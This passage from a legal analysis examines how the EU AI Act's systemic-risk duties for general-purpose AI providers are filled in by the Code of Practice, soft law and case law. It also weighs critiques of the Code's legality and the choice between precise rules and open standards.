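For the four specified risks, the criteria must include tiers, which are levels of risk defined at least partly by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, a provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. In every case it must add a safety margin, because its tests may miss something, the model may improve after the assessment, and users may get around the safeguards. The margin has to be "appropriate", which the glossary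 defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. This definition gives providers little help in deciding how large the margin should be.

Suppose two companies measure how much their models help beginners with a laboratory task that matters for biological weapons. One considers the risk unacceptable without further safeguards once the model doubles the beginners' success rate, and the other sets that limit at a fivefold increase. If both models triple the success rate, the first company has to add safeguards or withhold its model, while the second may treat the risk as acceptable. Both limits are measurable, and both companies can define a higher tier that their model has not reached. The AI Office might reject the second company's justification, but the company could not have looked up the right figure beforehand.

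Under the Code, a company may proceed with a model only if it has applied its criteria and found the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first take appropriate measures, such as restricting the model, delaying its release or recalling it.

The nearest thing to an official benchmark is the rule on "similarly safe or safer" models. A provider can skip outside evaluations for a risk if its new model scores no higher than a reference model, apart from minor differences, on tests of general and risk-specific capabilities, and if the provider has no other reason to think that the risk has materially increased. The reference model must be one the provider knows well, such as one of its own that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025.

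This suggests that the drafters were fairly comfortable with the risks of most models available in mid-2025, though a model can no longer serve as a reference if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Companies that advance the frontier face the hardest decisions but can rarely use the rule, because their new models score higher than earlier ones.

### Mitigating and reporting

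A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable can choose from many safeguards. Measure 5.1 gives eight examples, none of them compulsory, such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and initially limiting access to vetted users. Together, the safeguards it chooses must be appropriate and "sufficiently robust" against people who try to defeat them.

The cybersecurity commitments are much more exact. A provider's security goal must cover, among others, attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Encryption for stored model parameters must offer at least 256-bit security, and the provider must check who has access to unreleased parameters at least every six months. Providers can replace the listed measures with alternatives that achieve the same objective. The commitments can presumably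 be this precise because computer security is an older field with more settled practices.

By the time it releases a model, the signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report, although the Office may allow a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version. The report has to include:

- a detailed justification of why the remaining systemic risks are acceptable;
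- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- the results of relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each;
- a description of the safeguards and their limitations.

The signatory normally updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months. It must also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, which range from two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. These deadlines are more definite than any rule for what makes a justification good enough.

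### Large-scale discrimination as an example

Suppose two careful companies have developed similar models that employers across Europe use to sort job applications. Both must consider discrimination, because non-discrimination is one of the examples in Appendix 1.1. Each must then decide whether discrimination is a systemic risk.

Company A decides that it is not. Its tests find no more bias than in older models, so it concludes that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. It gives little weight to the number of users because dependence on reach is only a contributing characteristic. The drafters' statement, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, supports this approach. In it, they urged the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

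Company B has similar test results but decides that discrimination is a systemic risk. Research on bias and model size is mixed, and employers trust the newest models with more decisions. B can cite Appendix 1.3, which lists "discriminatory bias" and the number of end-users among the possible sources of systemic risk. It can also cite a recital on the precautionary principle, under which providers should extrapolate from current adoption rates when they identify systemic risks.

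A's work on this risk largely ends there. It must describe its identification process in the Model Report and keep track of its key decisions, so the AI Office can find out why A excluded discrimination. B has to analyse the risk, so it sends its model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. The model shortlists 50 per cent of applicants with majority-group names and 47 per cent of those with minority-group names. If a million minority applicants a year go through such a system, about 30,000 miss a shortlist because of their names.

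B now needs an acceptance criterion. Tiers based on capabilities fit badly, since a more capable model may discriminate less, so B can probably use another kind of criterion. Its choice determines the result, as this table with invented limits shows:

| Criterion | Limit (percentage points) | Limit after a safety margin of 0.5 | Result for a gap of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human recruiters | 6 | 5.5 | Acceptable |
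| No worse than B's previous model | 4 | 3.5 | Acceptable |
| A fixed maximum gap | 2 | 1.5 | Not acceptable |

B could reasonably defend each criterion. If the model replaces recruiters who are more biased, fewer people suffer discrimination than before. But 30,000 unfair rejections may be too many whatever the alternative is. Under the fixed maximum, B has to retrain the model or restrict its use in recruitment, and then assess it again.

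The two companies could therefore sell nearly identical models, with B adding new safeguards against discrimination and A not even analyzing it as a systemic risk. It is not obvious that either would have departed from the Code. For biological weapons, both would have to do the analysis, though they could still disagree about limits and safeguards. A is also taking a larger gamble than B, because if the AI Office decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, A will have skipped every later step.

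### Official guidance in 2026

In September 2026, the European Commission still presented the July 2025 text as the current Code. According to the Commission's questions and answers, last updated in July 2026, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. In the meantime, smaller pieces of guidance have been issued.

Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a summary by the civil society project CADE, reports that the taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses on 17 July 2026. Some providers' frameworks use these clauses for cases where a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system and the provider is considering making its own model more capable in response. The AI Office said that providers should use them only in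 exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

This is one of the few official statements that bear directly on acceptance criteria. Providers can infer that the Office does not completely reject criteria that depend on what competitors do, but they still have to guess which circumstances are exceptional.

On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published a longer piece of guidance, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It interprets Commitment 8, which concerns who within a company is responsible for systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist. Commitment 8 was already fairly definite, since it describes an arrangement that a company can adopt to be presumed to meet the commitment's main measure. The checklist should help a provider decide who judges whether a risk is acceptable, but it does not cover how to make that judgment.

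Other material is more tentative. The European Commission's official answers on AI agents (systems that can act on their environment) identify the Code's passages on autonomy and tool use, but describe the Commission's thinking as preliminary. The AI Office has also presented a workshop report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, and separately sought experts' input on embedded evaluations.

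A provider can also ask the AI Office directly. The Office has mainly supervised companies through technical compliance dialogues, and it expected these to intensify after August 2026, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. A company may learn in such a dialogue whether its limits are too lax, but its competitors learn nothing from it unless the Office publishes its position.

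GovAI makes nine recommendations for more specific practices on biological risk. Some depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. Two would have providers link each capability threshold to a named response and report in a standard format how much their models help an attacker. These would make companies' decisions easier to compare, though someone would still have to choose the thresholds.

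### Is a predictable process enough?

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) says the Code turns the Act's "high-level requirements into concrete standards". CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, expects the Code to improve AI safety meaningfully if enough companies adopt it.

A defender of the Code can argue that a process with documented reasons is a workable form of certainty. Nobody yet knows the right limit for most of these risks, so any number in the Code would have been partly a guess. But a company can know in advance that it must write a framework, examine the four specified risks, look for others, test its model, bring in outside evaluators and explain its decision. It must also set its criteria before the release, which makes it harder to relax them quietly when a launch date is close. The AI Office receives the framework early, so it can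 object before the company has done anything wrong.

Experts also tend to think such procedures work. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 possible measures. Depending on the type of risk, 70 to 86 per cent agreed that pre-release risk assessments are effective, and 62 to 87 per cent agreed that independent pre-release audits are. The survey was about reducing risk, however, and a measure can make models safer without making the law more predictable.

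*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) is more sceptical of providers' discretion. It argues that companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The criticism is too strong for signatories, which must justify their acceptance criteria to the AI Office and keep track of their key decisions. But most of that information does not have to be public, so other providers cannot use it to work out what limit is reasonable.

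The process also takes some interpretation. METR (2025) wrote an example framework based mainly on the final chapter, with placeholder sections for a developer to complete, and warned that it might not fully adhere to the Code. The warning may be routine caution, but METR evaluates models professionally and should be better placed than most companies to write a compliant framework.

The defenders' argument is strongest when the AI Office accuses a company of overlooking a risk, because the company can show what it considered, what evidence it had and why it reached its conclusion. The argument is weaker when the company followed every step and the Office just thinks the company's limit was too high. In the laboratory example, the second company could fully document why a fivefold increase was the right threshold and still not have known, when it released the model, whether the Office would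 accept that threshold.

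## How far guidelines and codes can supply legal certainty

Suppose the Code of Practice had set the limit in the laboratory example at a fivefold increase. A company that respected this limit would still want to know whether the Commission could fine it, and whether a court could decide that Article 55 had required a stricter limit. The answers depend on the Code's legal force, however clear its wording is. The objection's third premise is that guidelines and codes do not lawfully fill the gap that the definition of systemic risk leaves.

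### What each instrument binds

The table ranks the relevant texts by legal force.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it adds on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| The Act | Providers, the Commission and the courts | The definition in Article 3(65) and the duties in Article 55 |
| Delegated act | The same | No list of risks: the power covers only the computing threshold and the criteria for classifying models |
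| Implementing act | The same, within the limits of the Act | Nothing so far |
| Harmonised standard | Nobody, but following it creates a presumption of compliance | No standard exists |
| Code of Practice | Nobody by law, though signatories undertake to follow it | Four compulsory risks and a process for finding others |
| Commission guidelines | The Commission, to a degree | Who is covered, but not which risks count |
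| Report published for the Commission | Nobody | Advice on carrying out parts of the Code |

The Commission has one way to make binding rules about the content of the duty. Paragraph 9 of the amended *Article 56* allows it to adopt "common rules" for Articles 53 and 55 by implementing act, and these may cover the type and nature of systemic risks. But it may do so only if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if it considers the code inadequate. The Code was ready, so the Commission would first have to find it inadequate, even though most of the leading developers have signed it.

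Common rules adopted through an implementing act would also be limited, because such an act may not amend or supplement the law it implements. A court could therefore annul a rule that added a risk outside the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider for infringing the Act, but it does not make breaking a commitment in the Code an infringement in itself. To fine a signatory that broke a commitment, the Commission would have to show that the signatory also breached Article 55 or another provision of the Act.

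Reports such as the one of October 2026 on Commitment 8 (responsibility for risk within a company) are at the bottom of the table. The European Commission published that report, which reads like a legal opinion. It interprets the commitment by its wording, context and purpose, and takes account of proportionality and best practice in other safety-critical industries. Its advice may be good, but it interprets a voluntary code, which is only one way to comply with Article 55. A company that allocated responsibility differently would not breach the Act for that reason alone.

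### How courts treat soft law

Lawyers call official texts without binding force "soft law". The Court of Justice has given such texts some legal effects, mostly against the authority that issued them.

The leading case is Dansk Rørindustri (2005), about a cartel among makers of insulated pipes for district heating. The Commission had calculated their fines under guidelines it published after the cartel had ended. The Court held that such guidelines are rules of practice rather than rules of law, and that the Commission may depart from them in an individual case only if it gives reasons compatible with equal treatment. By publishing them, the Commission limits its own discretion, and departing from them without good reason can breach the principles of equal treatment or legitimate expectations.

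The companies still lost, because they should have foreseen that the Commission might change its policy on fines. Published guidelines therefore protect companies to some extent against arbitrary exceptions, but much less against a general change of policy.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is only indicative, but a firm that stayed well below it could object if the Commission fined it as a provider without explaining why it departed from the guidelines. However, as Palumbo (2025) points out in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, the guidelines do not explain what systemic risks are or how to assess them. They therefore do not limit the Commission's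 discretion on those questions.

In Grimaldi (1989), a man who had worked in Belgium wanted compensation for a hand condition that was not on the Belgian list of occupational diseases. He relied on Commission recommendations about such lists. The Court held that recommendations give individuals no enforceable rights, but that national courts must take them into consideration, especially when they help interpret national measures or supplement binding EU rules.

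National courts' duty under Grimaldi to consider Commission recommendations matters less for AI models than for most EU law, because the Commission alone enforces the rules on providers, and a company contests a fine in the EU courts. A national court might still have to consider the guidelines if, for example, a customer sued a provider for damages. Grimaldi less clearly covers the Code, which independent experts wrote and which is not a Commission recommendation.

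Soft law can also be unlawful, and an EU body cannot avoid review of its powers just by calling a text non-binding. In FBF (2021), a French banking federation challenged European Banking Authority guidelines on how banks should design and sell retail products. The Court held that nobody could bring a direct action to annul the guidelines, because they had no binding effects, but that a national court could ask it whether they were valid. It then checked whether the Authority had stayed within the powers the legislature gave it, and found that it had.

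None of these effects extends to the Court. The Treaties give it final authority to interpret EU law, so it can reject the Commission's reading of Article 3(65) even if every provider has relied on that reading.

Harmonised standards have stronger legal effects than the Code. In James Elliott Construction (2016), an Irish builder sued its supplier because the stone under a building in Dublin had swollen and cracked the floors. The Court held that the relevant European standard for such stone was part of EU law, though a private body had written it and nobody had to follow it. The Court relied on the Commission's control over the process and on the legal effects that follow when the Commission publishes a reference to a standard. The Court could therefore interpret the standard, so companies can get an authoritative answer about what a harmonised standard means. It is uncertain whether they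 could get such an answer about the Code, because its legal effects are weaker.

### The wording of Article 55(2)

The AI Act's text does not support the view of some commentators that the Code has the same effect as a standard. The law professor Martin Ebers wrote in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, April 2025) that following the Code would create a presumption of conformity once the Commission had adopted it. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a commentary from the same period, said that signatories would get the presumption as soon as the AI Office found the Code adequate. The law firm RPC made much the same claim.

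myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2* reproduces the paragraph in full. It has three sentences:

- Until a harmonised standard is published, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that they comply.
- Compliance with a harmonised standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity", to the extent that the standard covers the duties.
- A provider that does not follow an "approved" code, or does not comply with a harmonised standard, must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

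The sentence that grants the presumption of conformity mentions only standards. The legislature evidently knew how to cover both standards and codes, because it did so in the sentence about alternative means. Recital 41 of the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 confirms that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The law firm Mishcon de Reya had already told clients this in *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025).

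The sentence about alternative means is poorly drafted. No harmonised standard for these models exists, so no provider complies with one. Read literally, the word "or" would therefore require even signatories of the Code to show alternative means, and nobody could "rely" on the Code. The sensible reading is that only providers that follow neither the Code nor a standard have this duty.

If a company followed a standard that covers the duty in question, the presumption means that the Commission would have to show that the company nevertheless breached the Act. A company that followed the Code can offer this as evidence, but the Commission decides how much weight to give it. The difference may be small in practice if the Commission normally accepts the evidence, but the company cannot insist that it does.

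Even a standard might not help with the hardest questions. The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers, so a standard on how to test models would leave open whether discrimination is a systemic risk.

### How the Commission endorsed the Code

Under Article 56(6) as it stood until July 2026, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Separately, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it "a general validity within the Union" (original text at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

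The Act did not define general validity. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* compares it to German labour law, which lets the state extend a collective agreement to every employer in a sector. Under that reading, the Commission could have made the Code binding on companies that had refused to sign. The commentary also accepts a narrower reading, under which general validity would only have extended the Code's effect across the Union's territory.

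The Commission chose to assess the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, so the Code has never had general validity. On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, the Commission published an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The Board published its own assessment at the same time.

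An adequacy assessment still has some legal value. The European Commission says in its answers about a separate code, on labelling AI-generated content, that without an assessment, following that code would not have "the same legal and supervisory value" as evidence of compliance. The same presumably holds for the Code of Practice, because the amended Act uses the same procedure for both.

The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and made the Commission alone responsible for assessing codes, though it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Before the amendment, a lawyer could argue that an "approved" code in Article 55(2) meant one approved by implementing act, which would have left signatories with no approved code to rely on. Under Recital 41, providers should now be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

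The recital bases this on "Article 53(4) and Article 54(2)". Article 54 concerns the representatives that foreign providers must appoint in the EU, not codes, so the legislature presumably meant Article 55(2). The error is probably harmless, but unfortunate in a passage meant to clarify what providers may rely on.

The amendment clarified the Code's status by removing the Commission's power to give it general validity. Non-signatories no longer have to fear that the Commission will use this power, but the Commission has also lost the simplest way to give the Code greater legal force.

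### What a signatory can rely on

How much protection the Code gives depends on how definite it is on the point in dispute.

The Code is quite definite on some points. If a company updated its Model Report every six months, as the Code requires, and the Commission fined it for not doing so every three months, the company could rely on Dansk Rørindustri. The Commission did not write the Code, but it has published an opinion that the Code is adequate and announced that it will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they keep their commitments. A court would probably treat these statements as limits on the Commission's discretion, although none has yet ruled on this.

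The Code gives much less protection when it leaves a decision to the provider. Company A, in the earlier example, decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk of its model. The Code required A to consider the question but did not give the answer. If the AI Office later disagrees with A, it does not contradict anything that it or the drafters published. The same applies to a company that chose its own limit for its model's help with biological weapons. Soft law can bind the Commission only to what it contains, and the Code gives the least guidance on the questions that the Act also leaves open.

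The Code could also be clear but misstate the Act. If it excluded a risk that the Court later held to be covered by Article 3(65), the Act would prevail, and signatories would have to assess that risk from then on. Fining them for earlier conduct would be hard to justify, because a fine requires intention or negligence, and they had followed a text that the Commission called adequate.

Soft law can help a company foresee what the Commission will punish. In AC-Treuhand, the Court considered an old Commission decision, not only legislation and judgments, when it asked what a consultancy should have expected. A signatory that failed to assess cyber offence at all could hardly argue that a fine was unforeseeable.

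It is more doubtful that soft law could save the Act's definition if that definition is too unclear to be lawful. In Intertanko, the Court upheld the term "serious negligence" partly because national laws would define the offence. Those laws would bind the courts that applied them, but the Code is not binding. The Code also appeared in 2025, a year after the Act entered into force, and the Court normally judges an EU law's validity by the situation when the legislature adopted it.

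### Did the Code add duties to the Act?

Ebers thinks the Code might itself be unlawful. His article concerns the third draft, and he expected the Commission to adopt the Code through an implementing act. He argues that the Code would then be part of EU law, like a harmonised standard, so its drafting and content would have to respect the rule of law.

On procedure, he points out that a separate EU regulation governs how harmonised standards are written, while the Code rests on Article 56 alone. In his view, this left the drafting without structured rules, transparency or democratic safeguards. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part under great time pressure, and many of the academics who led the work had no legal expertise or experience with standards. He also objects that the Code was written without input from the European Parliament or oversight from the member states.

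This last complaint is overstated. The drafters met the AI Board and a working group of the Parliament during the drafting, and participants could comment in four rounds. The rest of the criticism is stronger. The independent experts who chaired the process did not need the participants' consent to the text, there was no formal vote, and the experts had to promise not to disclose details of the drafting for five years. People can be heard in a consultation on this scale without learning why the drafters rejected their comments.

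On content, Ebers gives three examples of duties that he cannot find in the Act:

- obtaining an external assessment of systemic risk before releasing a model;
- checking whether copyrighted data from third parties had been collected by software that respected website owners' instructions;
- taking steps against the risk that products built on a model repeatedly produce infringing content, and prohibiting such uses.

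An implementing act may not add duties to the Act, so he concluded that the Commission would exceed its powers by approving the draft unchanged.

The drafters of the final Code addressed one of these points by removing the check on third-party data, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. They kept a measure against infringing output and made another copyright measure stricter. Signatories must now actively exclude websites known for infringement, whereas an earlier draft required only reasonable efforts to avoid them. External evaluation also remained, with exceptions.

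Defenders of the Code can reply that it is voluntary, so a provider that considers external evaluation unnecessary can decline to sign and show that its own evaluations are adequate. They can also cite a passage that the law firm Paul, Weiss quotes, which says the Code is meant to help providers meet their duties "without creating new ones". This second reply is weaker because the passage only describes the drafters' aim, and a court would look at what the measures do.

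The Act also gives the Code's rule on external evaluation more support than Ebers acknowledges. Article 55 requires evaluation according to the state of the art, and Recital 114 mentions "independent external testing" as one way to carry it out, where appropriate. The Code goes further than the recital by making this option the normal rule.

His constitutional argument has since lost most of its basis, because the Commission issued an opinion instead of an implementing act and can no longer approve the Code in the way he feared. FBF suggests that a court could still review whether the Commission acted within its powers when it endorsed the Code. But someone would have to bring a case, and signatories have little reason to challenge a text they chose to sign.

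The overreach argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the Act is too vague, because a critic can't show that the Code adds a duty without knowing where the Act's duties end. Ebers can do this fairly well for copyright and external evaluation, where he compares the Code with specific provisions. It would be much harder to show that the Code had added a risk to Article 3(65), because people disagree about the limits of that definition.

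If Ebers is right about some measures, providers cannot treat the Code as a restatement of the Act. Following the Code gives a company good evidence that it has done enough, but a company that does less has not necessarily broken the law, because the Act may require less than the Code.

### The negotiators' letter

In March 2025, eight negotiators of the Act wrote to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen to object that the third draft fell short of the Act, weeks before Ebers complained that it went too far. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council. They objected that the draft made it "entirely voluntary" to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They considered narrowing an agreed text through a code both undemocratic and a source of legal uncertainty.

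The letter relies on case law that requires the legislature to set the essential rules of a subject itself. It cites a 2012 judgment about patrols at the EU's sea borders, in which the Court annulled a Council decision because it contained political choices reserved for the legislature. So if the legislature decided that risks to fundamental rights are systemic, the drafters of a code cannot make them optional.

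Guidance can make a provider's position worse if it is easy to follow but narrower than the Act, because it gives the provider false confidence. Before the Code, a careful provider might have assessed the risk of discrimination as a precaution. After reading a draft that called this risk optional, it might have stopped assessing it, although its duty under Article 55 had not changed.

The argument depends on the negotiators being right about the Act, and that part of the letter is weaker. They argue by analogy with the Digital Services Act that once a model is in the regulated class, its risks are inherently significant and need no further test. But the AI Act, unlike the Digital Services Act, defines systemic risk, and its definition requires a significant impact and a link to high-impact capabilities. A court would also give little weight to what individual negotiators wrote about the text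 a year after its adoption.

The final Code narrowed the gap between the two texts but did not close it, because signatories may still exclude risks to fundamental rights after considering them. If the negotiators' reading is correct, a signatory can follow every step of the Code and still breach the Act.

### Choices of substance without a mandate

The negotiators wanted the legislature's choices to prevail over the Code. Carey and Palumbo doubt that the legislature made the important choices at all.

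Carey argues that the Act leaves the definition and scope of systemic risk to private actors, including the companies whose models create the risk. He expects developers to use their technical expertise to limit the category to risks they can quantify and model. As evidence, he cites the third draft's treatment of fundamental rights as risks for "potential consideration". Drawing on research about online gambling, he also warns that an industry can use a code of practice to develop a morality of its own.

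Carey's description of the drafting is partly inaccurate. Developers commented on the drafts and had their own workshops with the chairs, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the text to 13 independent experts. The risks the experts chose also don't fit his prediction very well, because loss of control and harmful manipulation are hard to quantify. His account of what happens after a company signs is better supported, since the company then decides for itself which other risks are systemic and how much risk is acceptable.

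Palumbo turns this concern into a constitutional argument. He starts from Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which reserves the essential elements of a law to the legislature. He also relies on Meroni, a 1958 case about private bodies that ran a financial scheme for scrap metal, in which the Court held that an authority may delegate clearly defined executive powers that courts can review by objective criteria, but not wide discretion to make policy.

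Palumbo argues that this case law sets a general limit on who may make political choices, and that systemic risk management exceeds it. Interests such as public health or "society as a whole" have no settled legal meaning, so courts lack objective criteria for reviewing how a company protects them. The choices are also central to the law's purpose. For example, the legislature did not decide whether a provider must protect sustainability, although the answer affects what the law is for. Finally, a company trying to reduce a risk may restrict other people's rights, for instance if its model refuses to provide certain lawful information.

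Palumbo argues that the legal requirement for measures to be "reasonable" and "proportionate" is too flexible to guide companies. One company might suppress disinformation, another might label it and a third might do nothing, and each could call its response proportionate. In his view, the requirement therefore does not show that the legislature made the basic choice when it imposed the duty and that companies merely carry it out.

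A stronger reply, at least for the AI Act, is that a provider assessing its own model mostly decides about its own product, whereas the bodies in Meroni exercised powers that a public authority had handed to them. An employer that must keep its factory safe also decides which dangers matter and what to do about them, but nobody would call that legislative power. Palumbo accepts that the problem is clearer under the Digital Services Act, where platforms remove what their users write, and says only that something similar cannot be excluded for AI models. He also acknowledges that no Treaty provision expressly forbids delegation to private actors and that the Court has never ruled on political discretion in this kind of regulation.

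The critique is more persuasive against the Commission. If the AI Office rejects a company's decision that discrimination is not a systemic risk, it applies its own view of a contested value to a company it can fine. Courts can review the rejection, but they would have to find a standard for doing so in Article 3(65).

Delegation is a separate issue from clarity, but it affects whether guidance can lawfully fill the gap. If Palumbo is right that the open questions are political, a more precise code would not solve the problem. A list of twenty risks with a numerical limit for each would tell companies what to do, but its drafters would have had even less authority to write it than to write the present Code. If the open questions are mainly technical, such as how to measure how much a model helps an attacker, they can properly be left to experts. The duty contains both kinds of question, and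 the Code has a stronger legal basis when it explains how to test a model than when it decides which harms to society count.

### Providers that do not sign

Barry Scannell and Leo Moore, partners at the Irish law firm William Fry, made a more practical criticism after the final Code came out. The AI Office had promised to treat signatories that did not yet fully comply as acting in good faith, and to support them for a year instead of penalising them. Scannell and Moore warned that this created a "two-tier system" in which companies that declined to sign faced "immediate legal risk", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI guide 'leaves key questions unresolved'*.

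This was misleading as a description of the first year. The Commission had no power to fine any provider, signatory or not, under these rules before 2 August 2026. Both signatories and non-signatories already had to comply with the Act. The promise of good faith mostly described how the Office would treat signatories during a period when it could not have fined them.

The warning has become more relevant since the Commission's powers took effect. Non-signatories must show that their alternative means of compliance are adequate, and the Commission has said that they may receive more requests for information. Its guidelines suggest that they could compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. The Code thus becomes a reference point even for companies that refused to sign it, such as Meta. Non-signatories also have no commitments under the Code that could reduce a fine.

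Refusing to sign the code is still lawful. Article 55(2) expressly allows other ways to demonstrate compliance, and a company can adopt every measure in the Safety and Security chapter without signing. If the Commission then found those measures inadequate while accepting identical ones from a signatory, the company would have a strong equal-treatment argument. The Commission could answer that signatories also commit to reporting regularly and cooperating with the AI Office. That difference might justify supervising non-signatories more closely, but it would not justify judging the same safety measures differently.

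Signing the code has its own risks. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* notes that the Commission may first pursue companies that break their commitments, in which case signatories would face more scrutiny than non-signatories. Signing also gives the AI Office a detailed framework against which to check the company.

A provider that wants to use a different method altogether is in a harder position. It has to persuade the Commission that the method is adequate, but neither the Act nor the guidelines explain how the Commission will judge adequacy without the Code. The provider has to fall back on the wording of Articles 3(65) and 55, however uncertain that is.

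## Precise rules or open standards for a changing technology

Palumbo complains that the legislature left political choices to others. Defenders of the Act can answer that the legislature had little alternative, because nobody in 2024 knew what AI models would be able to do two years later. But the objection's fourth premise is that the pace of change does not excuse the gap.

Legal theorists distinguish between rules and standards. A bright-line rule specifies in advance what is required, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour. An open standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves whoever applies it to decide what it requires in each case. The AI Act uses both. A numerical threshold helps determine which models it covers, while the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is an open standard.

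### The cost of deciding early

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses the choice between the two in terms of cost. A rule usually costs more to create, because the legislature has to work out its content beforehand. A standard costs more to use, because everyone bound by it, and the authority that later judges them, has to work out what it requires. A rule therefore tends to be worth the higher initial cost when the same question comes up often.

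Suppose a regulator would have to spend €20 million on research to find a sound limit on how much a model may help someone make a biological weapon. Each time a provider has to decide whether its model is safe enough, it spends €300,000 on lawyers and experts without the limit, or €50,000 with it. If ten providers each make four such decisions a year, the limit saves them €10 million a year, so it has to stay valid for two years to pay for itself. If a thousand companies faced the same decisions, it would pay for itself in about a week.

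On these invented numbers, a standard suits the AI Act better than a precise rule, because Code of Practice drafters expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties, and a limit based on today's models might not last two years.

The example counts only what companies spend on finding out the law, but Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can learn its content cheaply. If a clear limit made a biological attack even slightly less likely, it would easily be worth €20 million. But a wrong limit could also do a lot of damage, so high stakes don't clearly favour either precise rules or open standards.

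The example also assumes that €300,000 buys a fairly reliable answer. It may do so when the question is whether a model's help with biological weapons is a systemic risk. But two good law firms could give opposite answers on whether discrimination is one, and paying them more would not help. Kaplow's argument justifies a standard whose content people can work out at some expense, but gives much weaker support to one whose content they cannot work out at all.

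Kaplow also distinguishes between when a law gets its content and how detailed it is. The Code, for example, is very detailed about what a provider must write down and when, but it leaves the acceptable level of risk to be decided later, so making it longer would not necessarily make it more like a rule.

### Can principles be more certain than rules?

Braithwaite's *Rules and Principles* (2002) argues that broad principles can provide more certainty than detailed rules, as well as more flexibility. He accepts that rules are more certain when conduct is simple and stable. But when conduct is complex, changes quickly and involves a lot of money, he argues that companies look for gaps between the rules that a principle would already cover. The legislature fills these gaps with more rules, until there are so many that nobody can predict which one an authority will apply.

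Research on nursing homes by Braithwaite and colleagues supports his view. Australian inspectors applying 31 broad standards agreed with one another more often than American inspectors applying hundreds of specific ones. *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design* argues more generally that adding complexity to law beyond a certain point makes its requirements less certain.

Braithwaite thinks principles work best when non-binding rules support them and when regulators and companies talk often enough to develop a shared understanding. The AI Act comes close to this arrangement, with its open duty, voluntary Code and regular dialogue with the AI Office. Braithwaite's argument is probably the best theoretical defence of the Act's design.

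That shared understanding is missing so far. Two nursing inspectors can visit the same home and compare what they saw, but Microsoft and the Act's negotiators drew different lists of risks from the same definition. The signatories' taskforce may narrow such differences over time, but Meta has not signed. Braithwaite also argues against hundreds of detailed rules, whereas Padova and Thess asked for a clear list of risk domains, and a list of a dozen risks would be very unlikely to become too complex to work.

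In *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty*, Raban (2010) argues that vague standards may serve capitalism and liberalism better than bright-line rules. His examples of vague terms include "reasonableness" and "negligence". Lawyers have argued over both in court for a very long time, so their application is easier to predict than their wording suggests. "Systemic risk" has no such history as a term for what AI models can do.

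### What principles need in order to work

Black (2008) is more cautious in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*. She studied Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which was moving towards broad principles when the financial crisis began. Supporters said principles let firms innovate and discouraged them from following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Critics, especially lawyers, said principles made the law unpredictable and let the regulator act retrospectively. Black thinks both can be right about different parts of the same regime.

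She argues that principles work fully only when the regulator and firms trust each other and firms want to do more than the minimum. The regulator must also communicate its goals clearly and enforce them predictably, and litigation must be restrained.

The AI Act meets these conditions unevenly. Most leading developers have signed the Code, which suggests some trust, although they also had other reasons to sign. The AI Office has communicated its goals quite clearly for biological weapons and much less clearly for discrimination. It is too early to call its enforcement predictable, because its main powers date from August 2026. Large technology companies seem unlikely to litigate with restraint, since they readily challenge Commission decisions. The FSA, by contrast, had extensive powers of its own and enforced its rules with little involvement from the ordinary courts. Even so, Black saw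 early signs that the tribunal hearing appeals against its decisions would demand considerable precision about what firms had to do.

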